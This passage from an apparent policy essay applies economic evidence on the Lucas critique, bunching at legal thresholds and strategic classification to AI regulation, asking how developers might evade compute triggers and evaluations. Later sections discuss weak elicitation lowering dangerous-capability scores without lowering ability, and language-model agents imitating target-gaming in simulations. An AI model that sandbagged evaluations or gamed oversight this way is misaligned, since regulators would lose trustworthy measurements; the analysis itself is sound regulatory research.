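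The simulations covered 82 quarters under the old policy and 61 under the new one, roughly as much data as economists have for the United States. The table shows how often each test detected the change, again with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| Test | Output equation | Inflation equation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 3% | 9% |
| Corrected for unequal noise | 17% | 45% |
| Corrected, with 150 quarters under each policy | 12% | 78% |

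In samples of realistic size, the corrected test still missed the change in the inflation equation more often than not, and it usually missed the change in the output equation even with twice as much data. But when Lubik and Surico applied a corrected test to actual American data, they found breaks in the Fed's own behaviour in 1980, in inflation in 1981 and in output in 1983. The uncorrected test had found no break in inflation or output.

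Part of this disagreement is about how much the Fed's policy changed. Lubik and Surico assumed that before 1980 the Fed had raised interest rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation. A response below one point lets inflation reinforce itself, because the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing falls when it should rise. Rudebusch ruled this out by adjusting his early rules upwards to keep his simulated economy stable. When Lubik and Surico tried a milder change, from 1.5 to 2.5 points, their corrected test detected the change in inflation 23 per cent of the time instead of 45. The two simulations are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, since people adapt more when a policy changes more.

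Lubik and Surico also had to consider whether the American economy became calmer after 1980 because it happened to suffer smaller shocks. In their simulations, smaller shocks reduced the volatility of inflation by 65 per cent and the new policy reduced it by 67 per cent, so volatility could not show which explanation was right. But the new policy also made bursts of inflation much shorter, cutting measured persistence by 58 per cent, while smaller shocks raised persistence slightly. Inflation did become less persistent in the United States, so they favoured the policy explanation. An analyst trying to explain a change in AI data can likewise look for something that should have changed under one explanation but not the other.

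### Policy changes too modest to alter expectations

Governments cannot avoid changing their policies, and discarding all their data each time would be impractical. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when officials can keep using relationships estimated from past data. In their model, policy occasionally switches between two regimes, and people cannot observe which one they are in, so they infer it from what the government does. An action can therefore affect the economy directly, and it can also lead people to believe that the regime has changed. Lucas's critique is about the changes in behaviour that follow from this belief.

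Leeper and Zha call an action modest if its direct effect is within the range people have come to expect, judged by the usual variation in such effects under the current regime. If the direct effect approaches two standard deviations, people may start to doubt that the regime is still in place, and forecasts based on the old relationships become unreliable. A large action does not always make forecasts unreliable, since the old and new regimes may be so similar that the difference hardly matters. Many of the changes the Fed routinely considered were modest, though big enough to affect the economy in ways officials cared about. Harrison (2014) recommends the same check for central banks that announce the future path of interest rates.

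They also found that a small, lasting change is more likely to make a model unreliable than a large, brief one. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agency's strictness varies from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of 1. A lenient agency averages 0 and a strict one averages 1. A developer initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the agency has become strict.

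If the agency acts at level 3 for one quarter, the developer's estimate rises to 39 per cent. But if the agency then acts at level 0 for the next five quarters, the estimate falls back to 5 per cent, and the developer treats the episode as an exception. If the agency instead acts at level 1 for six quarters in a row, the estimate rises to 51 per cent, although no single quarter was unusual.

By this reasoning, the succession of mild laws in California, New York and Illinois may change developers' plans more than June's order against two of Anthropic's models, unless the government takes similar action again. Regulators cannot yet apply Leeper and Zha's measure formally, because it requires a long record of how much policy normally varies, and AI regulation has about three years of history compared with decades for American monetary policy. An agency can still judge roughly how developers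 will respond. They are very unlikely to rethink their training runs because it has redesigned a form, but they may well do so if it announces that a trigger will soon decide which models they can release.

The size of the effect also depends on whether developers believe a law will last. Rudebusch's simulated households believed the new rule completely from its first day, but a developer that expects a court or a new government to overturn an AI law will adapt less. A relationship that stays stable in the law's first year could therefore still change once companies accept that the law is permanent.

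### French firms and Japanese cars

The tests described so far are designed to detect a change in a whole economy. A compute trigger mainly affects developers whose next model would otherwise land slightly above it, so the average effect over all models can be small even when the effect on those few is large. In the worked example, the old line is too low by an average of 0.5 for models that stay at the trigger, but the average error over all models is only 0.08 if developers' targets are evenly spread from 0 to 6.

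Economists often look for bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a rule's trigger and a shortage just on the other side. They count the cases at each value of the measurement, use those well away from the trigger to estimate how many there would have been near it without the rule, and compare this estimate with the actual count.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French labour law, which adds many duties when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the labour ministry detailed information about its staff. French data show a large bulge of firms just below 50 employees, which is absent from American data. In 2000, far fewer French manufacturing firms had 50 employees than 49.

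The number of firms normally falls quite smoothly as size increases, following a power law. If it fell with the square of size, for instance, firms with 50 employees would be only 4 per cent rarer than firms with 49, so a much steeper drop must have another cause. From the bulge, the gap above it and a general shortage of larger firms, Garicano and his co-authors estimated that the duties cost the firms they cover the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, a fairly small cost that still produced an effect obvious on a graph.

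Some firms had just over 50 employees, which the researchers attribute partly to data errors and partly to the cost of adjusting a workforce quickly. The bulge also included firms with somewhat fewer than 49 employees. So even where many firms clearly avoid a trigger, an analyst should not expect to find all of them exactly beneath it.

Japanese fuel-economy rules gave carmakers a reason to make cars heavier. The fuel-economy target fell in steps as weight rose, so adding a little weight could move a car into an easier category. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found excess numbers of cars around the weights where the target changed. They estimated that manufacturers had made 10 per cent of vehicles heavier in response to the policy, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which undermined the rule's purpose. They are also more dangerous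 to other people on the road, and Ito and Sallee put the resulting loss at roughly $1 billion a year.

A car's weight was a useful guide to how much fuel economy the government could reasonably demand, until carmakers had a reason to change it. Training compute is similar in that it is a useful guide to an AI model's capabilities until developers have a reason to change how much they use.

Firms do not always bunch below a size limit. Ito and Sallee mention research on American livestock farms that shrank their operations to stay under one. The US Clean Air Act exempts small firms in polluted counties, but other researchers found no evidence that firms had manipulated their size in response. Firms did choose to locate in counties that the restrictions did not cover, and a regulator looking only for bunching would have missed this. A developer might likewise respond to an AI rule by releasing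 a model in fewer countries, which would not show up in its training compute.

### Twelve models near a compute trigger

A statistical test needs many cases. The study of France's labour law used data on all of the country's many thousands of firms from 1995 to 2007, but very few developers train models anywhere near 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's response to the export limits was plain from individual chips, so detecting it did not require such a test.

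Suppose that twelve new models fall near a trigger, and that without a rule each would be equally likely to land above or below it. On average six would land above. If every developer avoids the trigger, none will, and chance alone would produce that result only once in 4,096 times. Partial avoidance is much harder to recognise:

| Share of the models above the trigger that move below it | Models left above | Probability of so few by chance |
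|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 61% |
| A third | 4 | 19% |
| Half | 3 | 7% |
| Two thirds | 2 | 2% |
| All | 0 | 0.02% |

A regulator that accepts a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time could infer avoidance only if two or fewer models were above the trigger. If each developer that would have landed above the trigger has a one-in-three chance of moving below it, the regulator will see so few only 18 per cent of the time. To detect avoidance on this scale four times out of five, it would need nearly 60 models near the trigger.

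An effect as common as the one in Japan would be almost impossible to detect with twelve models. If one in ten moved, that would be about one model, leaving five above the threshold. Five or fewer would be above it by chance 39 per cent of the time. So a regulator that finds no significant bunching among twelve models can rule out almost universal avoidance but very little else.

The calculation also depends on knowing what developers would have done without the rule. The regulator might include models further from the trigger to get a larger sample, but small models are more common than large ones, so over a wider range a model is more likely to land below the trigger. If the true chance of landing above is 40 per cent instead of 50, a count of four or fewer above the trigger will happen 44 per cent of the time with no avoidance. French researchers could estimate the natural pattern from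 a huge number of firms on both sides of the trigger, but an AI regulator would have only a handful of models, while the typical size of a training run kept changing.

Twelve models may not reflect twelve independent decisions. If each choice of size has an even chance of falling below the trigger, three companies that each use one size for all four of their models will put all twelve below it by chance one time in eight, compared with one time in 4,096 if each model's size is chosen separately.

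All of this is harder when developers don't disclose their compute. Suppose all twelve developers stop just short of the trigger, and outsiders' estimates of their compute are equally likely to be too high or too low. About six of the models will then appear to be above the trigger, as outsiders would expect if nobody had adapted. The errors can be large, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed. Developers who bunch at a trigger stop within a few per cent of it, so outside estimates that may be off by a factor of two or three are nearly useless for detecting bunching.

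Official records can also leave out the models most useful for detecting the effect. Developers have to notify the European Commission only about models above its trigger, so the Commission does not automatically learn of those just below, where any bulge would be. To look for one, it would need exact compute figures for models on both sides of the trigger, preferably with the dates on which developers chose each model's size.

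### Other reasons for a cluster

Even a clear cluster below a trigger would not prove that the trigger caused it. Developers may pick similar sizes because they have similar budgets, buy the same chips in similar quantities, or want a model that fits on a standard server. Any of these could produce a cluster just below 10²⁶ by coincidence, even if no law mentioned compute.

The French researchers could compare France with the United States, where firms faced no similar set of duties at 50 employees. Such a comparison is difficult for AI because the leading developers sell the same models in many countries. A regulator could compare them with developers that do not sell in Europe, but those companies probably also differ in budgets, chips and access to research.

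It is easier to look for clusters where no rule applies. If models cluster just below the EU trigger of 10²⁵ operations and also just below 3 × 10²⁵, where no duty begins, the trigger is a poor explanation for either cluster. A change in the trigger would be more informative. If the EU raised it to 3 × 10²⁵ and the cluster moved there within a year or two, the move would be hard to explain by ordinary technical reasons. But a developer already planning larger models might reach the new trigger at about the same time, so the regulator would still want to know when the developer made those plans.

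### The faster trend after April 2024

Rival causes also make a change in trend hard to interpret. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, with its compute trigger, in March 2024. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index accelerated by about 90 per cent in April 2024, and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete with 50 per cent reliability, accelerated by about 40 per cent that October. An analyst who relied on dates alone could easily conclude that developers had responded to the law by getting more capability out of each operation.

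Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points to technology instead. Epoch took four measures of progress and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, including a straight line, smoothly accelerating curves, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. This guards against choosing a complicated curve merely because it fits past data.

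Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and a combination of mathematics tests. On these three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch notes that within the same few months developers also put more effort into reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. It does not claim to have separated the effects of these changes.

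The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. It also warns that its WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a break reliably.

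The pattern across the four measures plays the same role here as the persistence of inflation in Lubik and Surico's argument. If reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark caused the acceleration, progress should have sped up most in mathematics and programming, where the three accelerating measures are concentrated. There is no obvious reason why a response to the AI Act would produce that pattern, and moving computing operations from pretraining to reinforcement learning would not have lowered the total that the Act counts. The law therefore probably explains little, if any, of the acceleration.

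Epoch could not establish the exact shape of the acceleration, because several smoothly rising curves fitted each measure nearly as well as the best one. This makes it risky to attribute a break to a particular law. Even if progress speeds up gradually, an analyst who fits a single break will get a date for it, and there have been so many AI laws and proposals since 2023 that one will usually be nearby. An analyst who tests ten unrelated dates at the usual 5 per cent significance level also has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one false break. Lubik and Surico handled this problem by requiring stronger evidence when they estimated the date from the data than when they had fixed it in advance.

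The index also tracks capability over time rather than against training compute. It can therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether developers near a trigger got more capability per operation than other developers. Testing that would also require each model's training compute.

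## Can structural modelling keep the measurements usable?

To predict the effect of a new trigger, a regulator needs to know why developers choose as they do, which compute records alone cannot show. Todd and Wolpin (2023) distinguish between evaluating an existing programme and evaluating an untried one. For an untried programme, the structural approach depends on finding parameters that really are structural. Economists have looked for them since the 1970s, with mixed success.

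### Estimating choices and expectations together

In 1980 Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent showed how to estimate models in which people plan ahead using sensible forecasts. In an invented example, a firm cuts investment by 2 per cent for each point of tax it expects next year, and half of any tax rise usually persists into the following year. When the tax rises by one point, the firm therefore expects half a point to remain next year and cuts investment by 1 per cent.

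A statistician who compares investment with this year's tax will find the 1 per cent cut and may mistake it for a fixed feature of the firm. Hansen and Sargent would estimate one equation for the tax and another for the firm, and require the firm's forecasts to agree with the tax equation. Tax records show that half of a rise persists, so the firm's true sensitivity is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2. If nine tenths of a rise persists under a new government, the statistician can predict a cut of 1.8 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that the old figure implies.

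Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built a whole miniature economy in 1982. Its households choose how much to work and save, its firms choose what to produce, and random changes in technology cause booms and slumps. They took most of the model's numbers from long-run averages and studies of households, then checked whether its ups and downs resembled those of the American economy. Later economists added prices and wages that adjust slowly, and called the results dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models. By 2008 the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and many other institutions were estimating them, according to Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*

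### Sims and the price of coffee

To estimate how buyers respond to the price of coffee, an economist wants something that changes the supply of coffee and leaves demand alone. If frost in Brazil affected only supply, the resulting price change would reveal how buyers react. Economists call this step identification. But Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, pointed out that Americans who read about the frost may stockpile coffee before the price goes up, in which case the frost also affects demand. Christiano (2012) explains that Sims found it incredible that a variable could matter to one side of a market and have no effect on the other.

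Sims accepted that rational expectations offers a partial way out. An economist can assume that the frost affects buyers only by changing the best forecast of the price, and estimate demand on that basis. But he thought expectations created more problems for identification than this assumption solved. He imagined a firm that has to hire one period ahead and faces unpredictable changes in demand. Its best forecast is always the average, so it always hires the same amount, and no amount of past data will show how it would react if it expected demand to change. Similarly, if tax rises never last in the tax example, the firm ignores every rise, and its sensitivity of 2 can't be estimated from the data.

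Records of AI developers may contain too little variation in what the developers expected from regulation. If the leading companies have all seen about the same chance since 2023 of a costly duty on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the differences between their runs don't show how they would respond if that chance rose.

Sims proposed vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the recent values of all the variables, with very few assumptions about what causes what. An AI agency could use one to forecast compute, test scores and adoption together. The coefficients would still be reduced-form, so the forecasts would be least reliable just after a major new rule. Sims thought the large models he criticized were still useful for forecasting and policy work, even though he did not find their causal assumptions believable.

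### Pricing habits that changed with inflation

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez asked whether the parameters these models treat as fixed really were fixed. Under a common assumption, named after the economist Guillermo Calvo, each firm has the same chance of resetting its price every quarter, whatever is happening in the economy. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let this chance drift over time and estimated it from 184 quarters of American data. The people in their model knew that such parameters changed and planned accordingly.

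Firms changed their prices much more often in the 1970s than in the late 1950s, when inflation was lower, and less often again as inflation fell in the 1980s and 1990s. This is probably because firms choose when to change their prices. Suppose a firm changes its price once it is 3 per cent out of date. With inflation at 2 per cent, it does so every 18 months, which looks like a one-in-six chance each quarter. With inflation at 6 per cent, it does so every six months, which looks like a one-in-two chance. An economist who treated one in six as a permanent fact about firms would be wrong as soon as the central bank allowed more inflation.

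Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez list several weaknesses in their evidence. Their estimates are imprecise, and they did not let different kinds of parameter drift at the same time. They also assumed that the typical size of the economy's random shocks stayed constant, so some of the apparent drift could be a change in the shocks. They still consider the evidence a strong sign that the standard pricing assumption is wrong, but they continue to use structural models.

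They also doubt that production technology stays fixed, and this doubt matters even more for AI. Companies develop new technology on purpose. When an input becomes more expensive, they look for methods that use less of it, and those methods change how output depends on each input.

In the worked example of a developer facing a compute trigger, capability was *c* = *k* + *e* and the cost was (*k*² + *e*²)/2, where *k* is compute and *e* is efficiency. Suppose that several years of research, which the trigger made more attractive, halve the cost of efficiency to *e*²/4. A developer with no duty to avoid will now choose *k* = *c*/3, where it used to choose *c*/2. To reach a capability of 2.8, it uses *k* = 0.93, which is below the trigger. If the government then repealed the duty, the developer would have no reason to go back to larger runs, so the regulator's original line, *c* = 2*k*, would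 still be wrong.

### Estimating less than the whole structure

Jacob Marschak noticed that many policy questions depend only on some combination of structural parameters, which may be easier to estimate than each parameter separately. James Heckman later named this Marschak's maxim.

The compute example has a combination of this kind. A regulator wants to know how capable a model just below the trigger could be. Developers that want a capability slightly under 3 stay at the trigger, and those that want slightly over 3 cross it, so the least capable model above the trigger is about as capable as the most capable one below it. Since the regulator already tests models above the trigger, it can use the weakest of them as an approximate upper limit for those below, without knowing what the duty costs or how hard it is to improve efficiency.

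The limit also works, more loosely, if developers respond to the rule by lowering their targets. The most capable model at the trigger then scores 2.7, and the least capable one above it scores 3.4. But the limit assumes all developers have similar costs. A company that can improve efficiency at half the usual cost will stay at the trigger with a capability of up to 4.7, above the limit of 3 inferred from its competitors' models. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests such differences between companies could be large.

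Public finance has a well-developed version of the maxim. Raj Chetty popularised the term "sufficient statistics" for it in 2009 (Kleven 2020, *Sufficient Statistics Revisited*). Suppose a government raises a tax slightly. It would collect another $100 million if nobody changed their behaviour, but people work a little less, so it collects only $80 million more. The missing $20 million measures the efficiency loss. Workers lose almost nothing by giving up their last few minutes of work, because they were nearly indifferent about those minutes, so practically the whole loss falls on the public budget. The economist can therefore measure the loss without knowing anything else about what the workers want.

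Kleven identifies three conditions:

- the policy change is small
- government policy is the only thing that distorts the market
- the economist can rule out enough kinds of response to leave a manageable number to estimate

A compute trigger violates the first condition, because a developer that crosses it takes on the whole duty at once. AI policy generally violates the second. Governments regulate advanced models because they could hurt people who neither built nor bought them, so a developer's response affects more than the public budget. Kleven extends the method to both situations, but the extensions require more information. For a large reform, the economist also has to estimate how people's responsiveness changes between the old policy and the new one. For harms to outsiders, the economist has to put a value on each harm, which may be harder than measuring the response. Kleven concludes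 that the versions economists can carry out in practice are themselves structural models, because they rely on assumptions about preferences where estimates are missing.

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) uses past surprises in policy instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agency once unexpectedly raised its strictness by 2 points for that year and 1 point for the next, and developers cut their training compute by 6 per cent in the first year. Another time, it unexpectedly announced a rise of 1 point for the following year only, and developers cut compute by 2 per cent immediately because their new models would still be on sale the following year. The agency now wants to know what would happen if it added 2 points this year and 3 next year. That plan equals the first surprise plus twice the second, so compute should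 fall this year by 6 + 2 + 2, or 10 per cent.

An analyst who had seen only the first surprise could imitate the plan by imagining a further surprise next year, which is roughly an older method by Sims and Tao Zha. The analyst would then predict a fall of 6 per cent this year, because the developers in this scenario would not expect the extra strictness. McKay and Wolf avoid that error by combining surprises that all arrive at the start, so that people expect the whole plan from the first day. Under their assumptions, the Lucas critique does not apply to the result.

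The assumptions are demanding because they require responses to be proportional, so that doubling the strictness doubles the effect. Responses to triggers are not proportional. In the compute example, doubling the cost of the duty raises the highest capability hidden at the trigger only from 3 to 3.4, and developers well below the trigger do not respond at all.

People must also care only about the policy they expect, not about what the decision to adopt it reveals. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, other developers may have suspected that officials had seen evidence of a specific danger. They would then have reacted partly to that suspicion, which an ordinary statute with the same requirements might not arouse.

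Finally, an exact answer requires as many different policy surprises as there are future periods to plan for. McKay and Wolf used two published series of surprise interest-rate changes, one short-lived and the other gradual, and closely approximated most of the alternative rules they tried, though not a fixed interest rate. AI policy has produced only a few surprises since 2023, and developers' methods changed a great deal between them. The approach is also poorly suited to lasting shifts, such as a new inflation target or a permanent licensing system for AI.

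### What a model of AI developers would contain

A structural model of AI developers would describe how compute, data and algorithms produce capability, what each of them costs, what developers want and what they expect regulators to do. Researchers know most about how compute and data affect pretraining. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted an equation to the results:

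loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became. The team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Epoch AI researchers refitted the equation in 2024, using data they had reconstructed from one of the team's charts, and got about 0.37 for β. Ten times as much data removes a little under half of the loss that comes from limited data if β is 0.28, and 57 per cent if it is 0.37.

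Even if everyone agreed on these numbers, they would describe only one model design trained on one kind of text, and cleaner data or a better design changes them. Post-training would need its own equation, and that equation's results would depend heavily on which tasks the developer chose for training.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold each year on average across the industry. A structural model needs an estimate of how much extra efficiency a developer would gain by spending more on research, which is harder to find. We can't infer this directly from past spending, because developers also learn from competitors' publications and sometimes get lucky.

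AI that speeds up AI research could change this part of the model quickly. If methods normally become six times as efficient in a year, and AI doubles the speed of research, they will become 36 times as efficient instead. A regulator that assumed the old pace would underestimate effective compute by a factor of six after one year. The error would be smaller if researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has begun to speed up research in this way. Each year's efficiency gain then depends partly on how capable the last model was, so a number estimated from 2024 data could be badly out of date by 2027 even if the law does not change.

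Some costs are easy to observe. Companies publish prices for renting chips, and a regulator could ask developers what they spend on staff and electricity. The cost of complying with a duty is harder to measure. Garicano and colleagues inferred such a cost from bunching among French firms, but there are too few AI developers for that. Costs would also change if AI agents took over more of the research. Developers would then find better methods mostly by running chips instead of hiring people, so a chip shortage would make both larger training runs and better methods more expensive.

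Developers' aims also matter. In the compute example, the regulator's error was twice as large when the developer held its target fixed as when it would settle for less. Prices and release decisions offer some evidence of these aims. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to explain by short-term revenue alone, though a company might do the same to protect its reputation and later profits. A developer's aims can also change when a competitor pulls ahead or new investors arrive.

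To estimate what developers expect from regulators, an economist could interview executives, study lobbying records, and check whether training plans change when a bill gains or loses support. Sims's objection is most serious here. Suppose researchers report that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks. The news makes a strict law more likely, but developers also learn from it that the ability is achievable and perhaps valuable. If they then change their training plans, the economist cannot tell whether they were responding to the prospect of a strict law or to what they learned about the ability. A court ruling that struck down an AI law on a procedural point would be more useful, because it would change the chance of enforcement without revealing anything about the technology.

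Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez considered 184 quarters a short record. Developers have faced compute triggers, or the prospect of them, for only about 13 quarters. A regulator building a structural model now would therefore have to set many of its parameters by judgement and try a range of values for each.

A rough model can still be informative. In the compute example, suppose the regulator knows only that the duty costs between 0.1 and 0.5, and doesn't know whether developers hold their targets fixed. The most capable model at the trigger could then be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.4. That range is wide, but all of it lies above the 2.0 that the old line gives, so the regulator would at least know that its estimate was too low.

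### Firms that learn where the line is

Researchers can also specify how firms learn and simulate the results. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms over 240 periods to test whether rules that a computer can check draw firms towards the legal limit. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing much more than the law requires to openly breaking it. It keeps a running estimate of how well each strategy has paid in similar circumstances, after fines, compliance costs and damage to its reputation. Firms also copy profitable competitors.

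In the simulation, each firm has an actual level of risk, with a legal limit of 0.58, but the regulator sees only a noisy score of that risk. The table compares results under vague rules and easily computed ones, averaged over the last 30 per cent of each run and across 30 runs for each kind of rule. "Just inside the limit" means within 0.045 of it.

| | Vague rules | Easily computed rules |
|---|---|---|
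| Firms whose actual risk is just inside the limit | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Firms whose score is just inside the limit | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| Harm to consumers (the simulation's own scale) | 0.175 | 0.202 |

A regulator relying only on its scores would think the cluster had grown by 12 percentage points, nearly three times the true increase. In a separate set of runs, He made the scores more precise and kept everything else as it was under vague rules. Actual clustering barely changed, at 37.6 per cent, but measured clustering was 37.0 per cent. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if developers began reporting their compute more accurately, because models that had always been close to a trigger would appear to have moved there.

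When the simulated regulator adjusted its limit and its audits in response to harm and clustering, harm fell to 0.194 but actual clustering barely changed. A different design varied the audits at random and added a review when signs of actual harm appeared. It lowered harm to 0.177 and clustering to 38.0 per cent without raising the expected number of audits. Most of the reduction in harm came from the review, since harm was 0.197 without the review and 0.179 without the random variation.

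The size of these effects depends on numbers the researcher chose. In the simulation, operating aggressively close to the limit costs a firm less than a third as much as ordinary compliance, so many firms unsurprisingly end up there. The simulation also pairs easily computed rules with faster imitation, faster adjustment and a change in how much harm loopholes cause, so part of the rise in harm follows from the set-up. Even with high penalties, open non-compliance made up 48.5 per cent of firms' choices under fixed, easily computed rules, which would be very strange behaviour for a handful of closely watched AI companies.

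### A simulated market for test scores

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI developers more directly. Six developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work over 40 monthly rounds. Customers choose among their models, funders supply money, and a regulator steps in after incidents. Each model is stronger or weaker in each of six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. The 13 tests weight these abilities differently, and the developers have to guess the weights from their scores. In some runs the developers, funders and regulator follow fixed rules, and in others a language model makes their decisions.

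The researchers compared public tests with secret ones that weighted the abilities somewhat differently, to see whether secrecy makes scores a better guide to how well a model serves its users. When language models made the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap between score and user satisfaction on ten tests and widened it on three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three tests widened in all ten runs.

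A simplified version of the clinical test, with invented scores, shows how this happens. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. If the public test weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, the model's overall score is 0.57. If the secret version uses weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the score rises to 0.61, although the model is no better at medicine and its users are no happier. In the simulation, developers' models are stronger at reasoning because most of the tests reward it.

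Keeping the weights secret hardly changed what developers did. Dave and colleagues scored the developers' final abilities from the runs with fixed rules using both sets of weights, and the difference in scoring accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the effect. But the developers' earlier adaptation to the whole collection of tests still mattered. When the researchers used the developers' starting abilities instead, they got the wrong direction on three tests, because the imbalance between reasoning and knowledge had not yet developed. They also did not ask the simulated developers to work out and exploit the secret weights, which a real company might try if its score had legal consequences.

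The simulation's findings about the three tests do not show which real benchmarks to distrust. When Dave and colleagues began the simulation with a different set of tests that included one of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and have not checked whether secret versions of any real benchmark shift credit in this way.

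### What simulated behaviour can establish

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a result. In He's simulation, firms cluster near the limit without anyone instructing them to do so as a group, so such clustering doesn't require a conspiracy. A simulation can also reveal side effects that a regulator had not considered, and Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, recommends using it this way in AI policy. Researchers can also use a simulation to test a detection method, because they know what the simulated firms did, as Lindé and Rudebusch did for the standard test of the Lucas critique.

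The simulation cannot establish that real developers resemble the simulated ones, or how large their response would be. Running it more times does not help. With enough runs, He could show that a difference of 0.025 in harm was very unlikely to come from the simulation's random numbers, but that is not evidence about real companies.

Simulated companies are more flexible when language models make their decisions, but this problem remains. A language model learns how companies behave from text written under earlier rules, so its choices may reflect those rules. Its training text also includes many accounts of companies gaming targets, which it may imitate. In one small comparison by Dave and colleagues, even the direction of an effect on market concentration depended on whether language models or fixed rules made the decisions.

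Modellers can gain some confidence in a simulation by checking it against a case they did not use to build it. For example, they could give simulated chipmakers Nvidia's costs and the American export limits of October 2022, then see whether they come up with something like the A800. This would be a fair test if the simulated firms followed simple learning rules, but a language model might succeed merely because it had read about the real chip.

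## Which monitoring designs hold up when developers know about them?

A regulator that cannot model developers well enough to correct its measurements can instead choose measurements that developers would have to give up a lot to distort. Computer scientists and economists have studied this choice in schools, lending and employment, where the people being judged also know the rules. Their results suggest judging each monitoring design by what a developer would lose by distorting it. A developer can lower its score on a test by making one attempt instead of ten, which also saves money, but to get under a revenue trigger it has to sell less.

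### Rules that allow for the response

Pupils tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that if a school used this fact in admissions, parents would soon buy many books and leave them unread. The paper models the problem as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and can change what Jury sees, but doing so lowers Contestant's payoff. Jury wants to sort people by what they were like before they changed anything.

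Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than acceptance is worth. Suppose a school place is worth $2,000 to every family, books cost $20 each, and the school wants families that would have owned 100 books anyway. A family will buy up to 100 extra books to get in, so the school should ask for 200. A family with 101 books will buy the other 99, and a family with 99 will give up. The school admits the right families, but many of them have to buy books they don't want.

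The same method works in the compute trigger example, where developers would lower *k* by up to 0.5 to avoid the duty. A regulator that wants to monitor every model with a capability above 2, which used to correspond to *k* = 1, should therefore set the trigger at *k* = 0.5. Developers that want a capability above 2 will cross it, and the rest will stay below. However, those that want between 1 and 2 will spend extra on efficiency to stay under the trigger. The regulator also has to know what the duty costs. If it costs 0.49 instead of the assumed 0.25, developers will lower *k* by up to 0.7, and models with a capability of up to 2.4 will go unmonitored.

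Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, like the price of books. They proved the problem intractable for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable in general. With so few leading AI developers, computation is unlikely to be the obstacle, and the regulator's ignorance of the developers' costs matters much more.

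Hardt and colleagues used data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, to build a filter that allowed for spammers' reactions. It beat a standard filter even when their estimate of how hard it was for spammers to adapt was well off and the spammers adapted only a little. A rough allowance for adaptation may therefore be better than none.

### Real improvement and unmeasured work

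People can respond to a measure in ways the evaluator wants, as when a student studies for an exam. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator who sees only scores can get people to improve instead of gaming the measure. In their main example, a student can cheat on the exam, copy homework answers from the internet, or study, which raises both the exam and homework scores.

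Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to both a student's exam and homework scores, an hour spent preparing to cheat adds 4 to the exam score alone, and an hour of copying adds 5 to the homework score alone. If only the exam counts, cheating adds the most to the final grade. If the exam counts for half, an hour of study adds 3 to the final grade, cheating adds 2 and copying adds 2.5, so the student studies. The same is true for any exam weight between 40 and 75 per cent.

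Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 8 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each gains 4 points on both scores, more than the 3 on each from studying, so no choice of weights will encourage studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, no sensible rule can induce the desired effort if people can swap it for some mixture of other activities that does better on the measures. They also prove that a simple weighted sum is enough when no such mixture exists.

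For dangerous capabilities, a regulator might want developers to remove material about weapons from the training data, which lowers the model's score by lowering its ability. Weak elicitation also lowers the score, but it leaves the ability unchanged and takes less effort. A regulator that looks only at scores has the same problem as the teacher whose students can gain 8 points an hour by cheating. The regulator could add a second measure that weak elicitation makes worse, such as the number of attempts and hours the testers spent.

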